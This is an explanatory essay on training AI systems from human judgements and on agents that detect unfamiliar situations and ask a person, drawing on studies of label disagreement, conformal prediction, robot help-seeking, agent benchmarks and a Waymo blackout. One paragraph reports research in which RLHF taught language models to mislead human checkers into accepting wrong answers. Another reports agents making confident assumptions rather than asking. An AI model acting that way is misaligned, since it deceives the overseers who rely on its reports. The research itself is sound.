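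Human labels may not be necessary for much of this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that raised a small Mistral model's score on commonsense morality from 67% to 96% without human labels. The model had presumably learned the usual verdicts from ordinary text.

People and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one of Machidon and colleagues' questions, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. The researchers scored how closely two judges agreed in their choice of moral principles, from 0 to 1. On commonsense questions, the average was 0.42 for two people, 0.35 for a person and a model, and 0.69 for two of the leading models. People also differed from each other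 in their reasons, so a learner given only the verdicts could adopt any of several rules.

### How much judges disagree

Selecting questions for agreement hides how common disagreement is. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to questions about gender. The raters gave differing scores 85.3% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as disagreement. But some differences were systematic, with men rating the answers as less toxic than women did.

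However, a judge's background doesn't help much in predicting their verdicts. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, most of them borderline. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the judges' traits explained 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variation was between requests, so traits could not have explained a large share. Still, a firm that picks one manager from each age group can't assume it has covered the range of opinion.

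Labellers' culture can affect their answers even on questions chosen for agreement. ETHICS used English-speaking labellers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and Indian labellers matched their answers on 93.9% of commonsense questions. Some of the disagreement on the remaining 6% could come from carelessness rather than a difference in values.

Language models often fail to reproduce such disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, each with many human verdicts, and had ten models judge each one as many times as people had. The models' answers were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average. The models tended to repeat one answer, usually "acceptable". *Who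 Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports the same tendency in choices between transplant patients. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but not always in the cases where people were undecided.

### Ten managers and one label

Suppose ten managers consider whether the office assistant may tell the client directly that a colleague has overcharged them. Six say yes and four say no. The firm stores the majority label, "permitted", so the learner gets exactly the same label as it would have if all ten had agreed.

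With 100 different cases split the same way, the training set would contain 100 "permitted" labels and no record of the 400 opposing votes. If the same four managers dissent each time, perhaps because they handle legal complaints, the assistant learns nothing from their experience. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data, argues that majority voting often silences minority groups in this way.

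*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts such hard labels with soft labels, which keep the spread of answers. Here the soft label is 60% "permitted" and 40% "not permitted". If q is the share of judges who say "permitted" and p is the probability the learner gives to that answer, the loss becomes

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q.

| Learner's probability for "permitted" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the six-to-four split |
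|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

When ten votes split six to four, training on the majority label pushes the learner towards certainty, while training on the proportion of votes keeps its predicted probability near 0.6. Storing all ten votes as separate examples has the same effect as training on the proportion, so the loss of information comes from taking the majority vote, not from the learning method.

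An assistant that always takes the more popular option will tell the client under either kind of label. The soft label changes its behaviour only if the engineer uses the 0.6, for example by requiring 0.95 before any action the firm can't undo.

### Results of training on the spread

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the spread of their answers is a more accurate target than any single answer. This would explain why models trained on soft labels often have more realistic confidence.

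Other results are mixed. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxic answers about 53% more than majority voting did. But answers had about three ratings each, so keeping them all also made the training set larger, which may explain part of the gain. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, soft labels made models match people's judgements better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. The models also marked too many comments as contested. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports no significant improvement from soft labels on posts where labellers disagreed about hate speech.

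Another approach is to predict each labeller's answer separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) shows that a model can learn individual labellers' patterns of moral judgement, so their disagreement isn't merely random. To use such a model, the assistant has to know whose judgement to predict. Even if it knows that the legal manager objects and the sales manager doesn't, somebody still has to decide which of them it should follow.

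*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests adding rules learned from underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority. The added rules can only mark more content as unsafe, so they protect a minority who see a danger others miss, but not a minority who think the majority is too restrictive.

### Noise and lasting disagreement

A six-to-four split could mean that every manager is unsure and would say "permitted" 60% of the time, or that six managers firmly believe it is permitted and four firmly believe it isn't. Telling these apart requires asking the same managers again. Unsure managers would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while firm ones would always do so.

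Two studies found that people answer repeated moral questions inconsistently, but far from at random. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question differed from the person's usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. The rate was higher when each patient had some advantage over the other. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had found rates of 10% to 18% on controversial cases.

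More answers can correct random slips but not an error that the judges share, as with a language model's votes on maths problems. They also can't settle a case on which managers disagree, though they can show the firm more precisely how large the disagreement is. If managers in general are split 60 to 40, the result from ten of them will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and the result from 1,000 by about 1.5.

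People can also change their minds for good reasons. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. An engineer should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from reflection, but the choices alone don't show which it was. The researchers therefore recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. Models trained on the least consistent participants had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the most consistent.

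### When the agent knows more than the judge

Ten managers can all agree on a label and still be wrong if the assistant has seen something they haven't. Suppose 100 deletion requests look identical to the managers, but for ten of them the assistant has read a letter from a client's lawyer, stored in another folder, that makes deletion wrong. The managers approve all 100, so ten of their labels are wrong. Asking more managers would produce the same ten errors, but showing them the letters would probably correct those labels.

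In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how training on approval can make this problem worse. People checked language models' answers within a few minutes, before and after the models were trained on feedback that rewarded convincing answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often afterwards, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

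People with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of the errors. Wen and colleagues could count the errors because each task had a known correct answer. A firm rarely has one for its own decisions, so it could easily take agreement among its managers as evidence that they are right.

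## Noticing an unfamiliar situation and asking a person

An agent can ask a person what to do when its labelled examples don't cover a situation, but only if it detects the gap. Engineers detect gaps mainly by comparing several trained policies, by measuring the distance to the nearest labelled example, or by calibrating how sure the agent must be before it acts alone. Researchers have proved guarantees for versions of all three, under quite different assumptions.

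### Disagreement among policies

The first method works as follows:

1. Train several policies on the same labels, starting each from different random settings.
2. Give all of them the new situation.
3. Measure how much their answers differ.
4. Let the agent act if the difference is below a threshold. Otherwise, ask a person.

The policies were all trained to match the same labels, so they tend to agree on situations similar to the labelled ones but can disagree on others. In the driving experiment with expert takeovers, the learner was most likely to crash in situations where the policies disagreed strongly. But the policies can share a mistake. Five copies of the office assistant that learned from the same routine requests may all choose to delete records at the company facing a lawsuit.

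*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that uses disagreement between candidate rules as an exact test of when not to answer. The learner starts with a finite list of rules, one of which is right. For each new case, it works out the answer under every rule still on the list. If the answers agree, it gives that answer. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know", receives the right answer and removes every rule that got the case wrong.

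Each question removes at least one rule, so a learner with H rules asks at most H − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One customer starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a second customer is there to keep the peace. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 89 questions are enough.

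A "knows what it knows" learner must meet two conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be within ε of the truth, and the number of times it replies "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit. Both conditions must hold even if an opponent chooses the cases, so they also cover new cases that come from the agent's own mistakes or from a new workplace.

This reliability can require many questions. Suppose deletion is right only when every condition on some unknown list holds, and the list draws on n yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "keep" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that is not allowed to guess can need a number of questions proportional to 2 to the power n/2, which is about a million for 40 features. If any rule could be the right one, as in Yudkowsky's counting argument, it has to ask about every kind of request that nobody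 has labelled. Later researchers studied learners that ask less often but are allowed a few mistakes.

The guarantee also requires the right rule to be on the list. If the rules depend only on who sent the request and how old the records are, they can all permit a deletion that a lawsuit makes wrong. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

### A Bayesian imitator that defers

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied a similar idea to people who act partly at random. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of the models that predicted the action well. At each step it then does the following:

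1. Rank the models by weight, and shortlist each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the office assistant has two shortlisted models of the manager. For one request, the first model gives deletion a probability of 0.85 and keeping 0.15, while the second gives 0.10 and 0.90. The lower figure is 0.10 for deletion and 0.15 for keeping. These add up to 0.25, so the assistant asks the remaining 75% of the time. If both models gave 0.10 and 0.90, it would never ask.

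Let w be the starting weight of the true model. The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability tightens slowly as events get rarer.

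The theorems hold even if new situations don't resemble old ones and the agent can't start again after a disaster, but they assume that the list contains an exact model of the demonstrator, which the researchers call infeasible in many real settings. With three actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the true model stays on the shortlist with 99% probability, but the limit on the sum is about 7 × 10¹⁹, which is so high that an imitator could ask at every step of any realistic deployment without exceeding it.

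A toy experiment went much better than this worst case. The imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million candidate models of the human agent that included the true one by construction. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Only three in eight steps involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

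### Distance from the labelled examples

An agent can also detect an unfamiliar situation by looking for a similar one in its records:

1. Store each situation in which a person answered a question, together with the answer.
2. In a new situation, let the trained policy propose an action.
3. Find the nearest stored situation in which the person chose that same action.
4. If it is further away than a threshold, ask the person and store the answer. Otherwise, carry out the proposal.

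The comparison uses only cases with the same action, because a similar email that the manager kept doesn't support deleting this one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analysed a method of this type for mistakes that nobody can repair. They give each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities over the run. The goal is an agent whose product is close to that of the mentor, the person it can ask for help.

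They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls towards zero, there are tasks in which a perfect mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes it. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and decides by coin toss which action is right in each, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in another. For example, an agent that makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections and asks 300 questions has to guess in at least 97% of the sections. If a wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of only one in 40,000 and half the guesses are wrong, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is less than one in 100,000.

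Few questions are enough under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known family that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. And similar situations have to allow similar actions, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from a nearby situation s′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between s and s′. The trained policy makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. As the run gets longer, both the total added risk and the share of decisions where the agent has to ask the mentor fall towards zero.

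The first result covers only safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also do useful work, where their actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the world. Without help, such an agent has no reliable way to do well, because an untried action could lead to lasting success or lasting ruin. If it can ask a mentor, then under the same assumptions as the first result, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it rarely needs to ask as time goes on.

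Questions may take a long time to become rare. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2025 safety result's limit on questions over T decisions grows with T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the limit for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 but more than 500,000 when n is 10, and describing an email takes far more than ten numbers.

Local generalisation also shifts the difficulty to measuring the distance between situations. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two spots as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but it does need distances that reflect danger. Otherwise the childminder robot would treat the playground beside the river as familiar and would not ask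 a person.

### Conformal prediction

A policy's own probabilities are another possible warning sign, but a network can give a wrong action a high probability. Conformal prediction uses past cases to work out how far to trust the probabilities, then produces a set of candidate actions. The agent asks a person unless the set contains exactly one action.

Suppose the firm accepts a 20% error rate and has nine past emails, not used in training, for which it knows the right action.

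1. Record the probability that the assistant gave to the right action in each email: 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get a score: 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85.
3. Multiply the number of emails plus one by the required success rate. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth smallest score, 0.65.
4. For a new email, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

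| New email | Assistant's probabilities | Actions kept | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client wants a copy of an invoice | Send it 0.93, ask for details 0.05, decline 0.02 | Send it | Sends it |
| Outsider wants a confidential file | Decline 0.52, request proof of identity 0.40, send it 0.08 | Decline, request proof | Asks the manager |

If the new email comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the set contains the right action at least 80% of the time. The new email's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, and the set leaves out the right action only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens at most two times in ten. This holds however bad the assistant's probabilities are, because worse probabilities lead to larger sets and more questions.

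The argument fails at the company facing a lawsuit. Suppose an internal address asks for a deletion, and the assistant gives 0.97 to deleting and 0.03 to keeping. Only "delete" passes the threshold, so the assistant deletes the evidence without asking. The right action was to keep it, and that action's score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, higher than all nine old scores. Every such request would rank last, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. If 30% of the new company's messages are like this, and the set still contains the right action for 80% of the rest, it contains the right action for only 56% of all messages. The firm would need fresh labels from the new company to notice the drop.

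The 80% is also an average over all emails. If 5% of messages are deletion requests, the method could still meet its target while leaving the right action out of the set for every one of them. The method also can't be calibrated on cases where managers don't agree on the right action.

### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction with robots directed by a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and takes the model's probability for each. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole run by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole run.

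In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was both a metal bowl and a plastic one. The comparison method added up the model's raw probabilities until they passed a set total.

| Task and method | Tasks completed | Steps at which the robot asked |
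|---|---|---|
| Sorting, never asks | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting, raw probabilities | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, raw probabilities | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% |

Asking roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and calibration reduced the number of questions. The robot still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. When the researchers switched the language model to GPT-3.5, which was worse at choosing among the options, the plans stayed as accurate, but the rate of asking in the kitchen rose to 86%.

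Ren and colleagues also tried measuring disagreement in simulation. They gave the model 20 different prompts and counted how often it gave each answer. This worked well at moderate success rates, but it needed 20 times the computation. In some scenarios none of the 20 answers was right, so lowering the threshold could not help.

The test scenarios came from the same source as the calibration scenarios, so these results don't show what KnowNo would do in a changed setting. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

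### How often language agents ask

Language agents can decide for themselves when to ask, without a calibrated threshold. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, people removed three to five necessary facts or made them vague. For example, a task might be to count the "quick" pit stops in a motor race, with no definition of quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which supplied a fact only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

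The table shows the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
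| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On programming tasks, the same models solved 67% to 85% when they had all the facts and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. They usually filled a gap with a confident assumption and carried on. The drop is this large partly because failing to ask about one gap ruins the task. If gaps are independent, an agent that asks about each one 61% of the time would ask about every gap in a task with four gaps 14% of the time.

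Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents almost never solve without asking, so the figures overstate how often a missing fact causes failure in ordinary work. The results still show that agents which are good at a task can be bad at noticing what they haven't been told. Many gaps appear only once work has begun, which counts against having an assistant ask all its questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

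Agents can also ask too much. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that strong programming agents often burden users with redundant questions when instructions are ambiguous.

Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer either. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 records of people working with programming agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to require. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

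They then built 64 tasks around this problem. In one, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to make it retry the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a retry would charge the customer twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, and a question about how to retry wouldn't reveal it.

Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates on these tasks 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the owner's instruction was partial than when it was complete, even though they could ask questions and had four chances to submit their work and hear what had gone wrong. Most failures happened because the model didn't open the decisive record or didn't use what it showed. An assistant handling deletion requests may therefore do better to check for a legal dispute than to ask a manager who hasn't heard of one.

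### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the best-documented systems for requesting human confirmation. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the congestion, and Waymo paused its service. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, according to a Waymo director, the cars coped at first, but requests piled up as the outage lasted into the evening.

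City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Some cars blocked emergency crews and buses. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had spoken of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one emergency crew waited on hold for 53 minutes.

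If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour it holds 600 cars, the last of which will wait 15 minutes. The theorems about asking limit how many questions one agent needs over a long run, but not how many agents ask at the same time, and a power cut makes the whole fleet unsure at once.

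An unfamiliar situation can also cut the agent off from the person it would ask. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. An agent that asks for help therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. The office assistant can leave the records where they are, but a car that stops at a junction blocks traffic. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if each car requests help as though it were alone.

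The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this, since the cars already had a suitable rule for dark signals. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It then began giving cars information about regional outages so they would cross more decisively.

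These records show that the overload happened and roughly why, but not whether the checks made the roads safer. To judge that, an investigator would need to know how often the remote worker overruled the car, or how a similar fleet without checks would have fared in the same blackout. The two main figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because one counts signals and the other counts stoppages, and traffic ahead can stop a car for two minutes. Human drivers were also stuck that evening, but nobody logged their delays in the same way. So the records can't show whether the update, which reduces questions, also lets through mistakes that a remote worker would have caught.

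Later incidents are just as hard to interpret. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power. One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, though nobody was hurt. Heavy traffic alone may have stranded the cars, without any failure in how they asked for help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August the company was expanding across 15 US cities and its cars were still meeting situations they had no set response for. A growing fleet will produce more such reports even if each car is improving, so a count of incidents is hard to interpret without the distance driven.

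A regulator may still have to act on records like these. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, where temporary lanes and barriers can make a road unfamiliar overnight.
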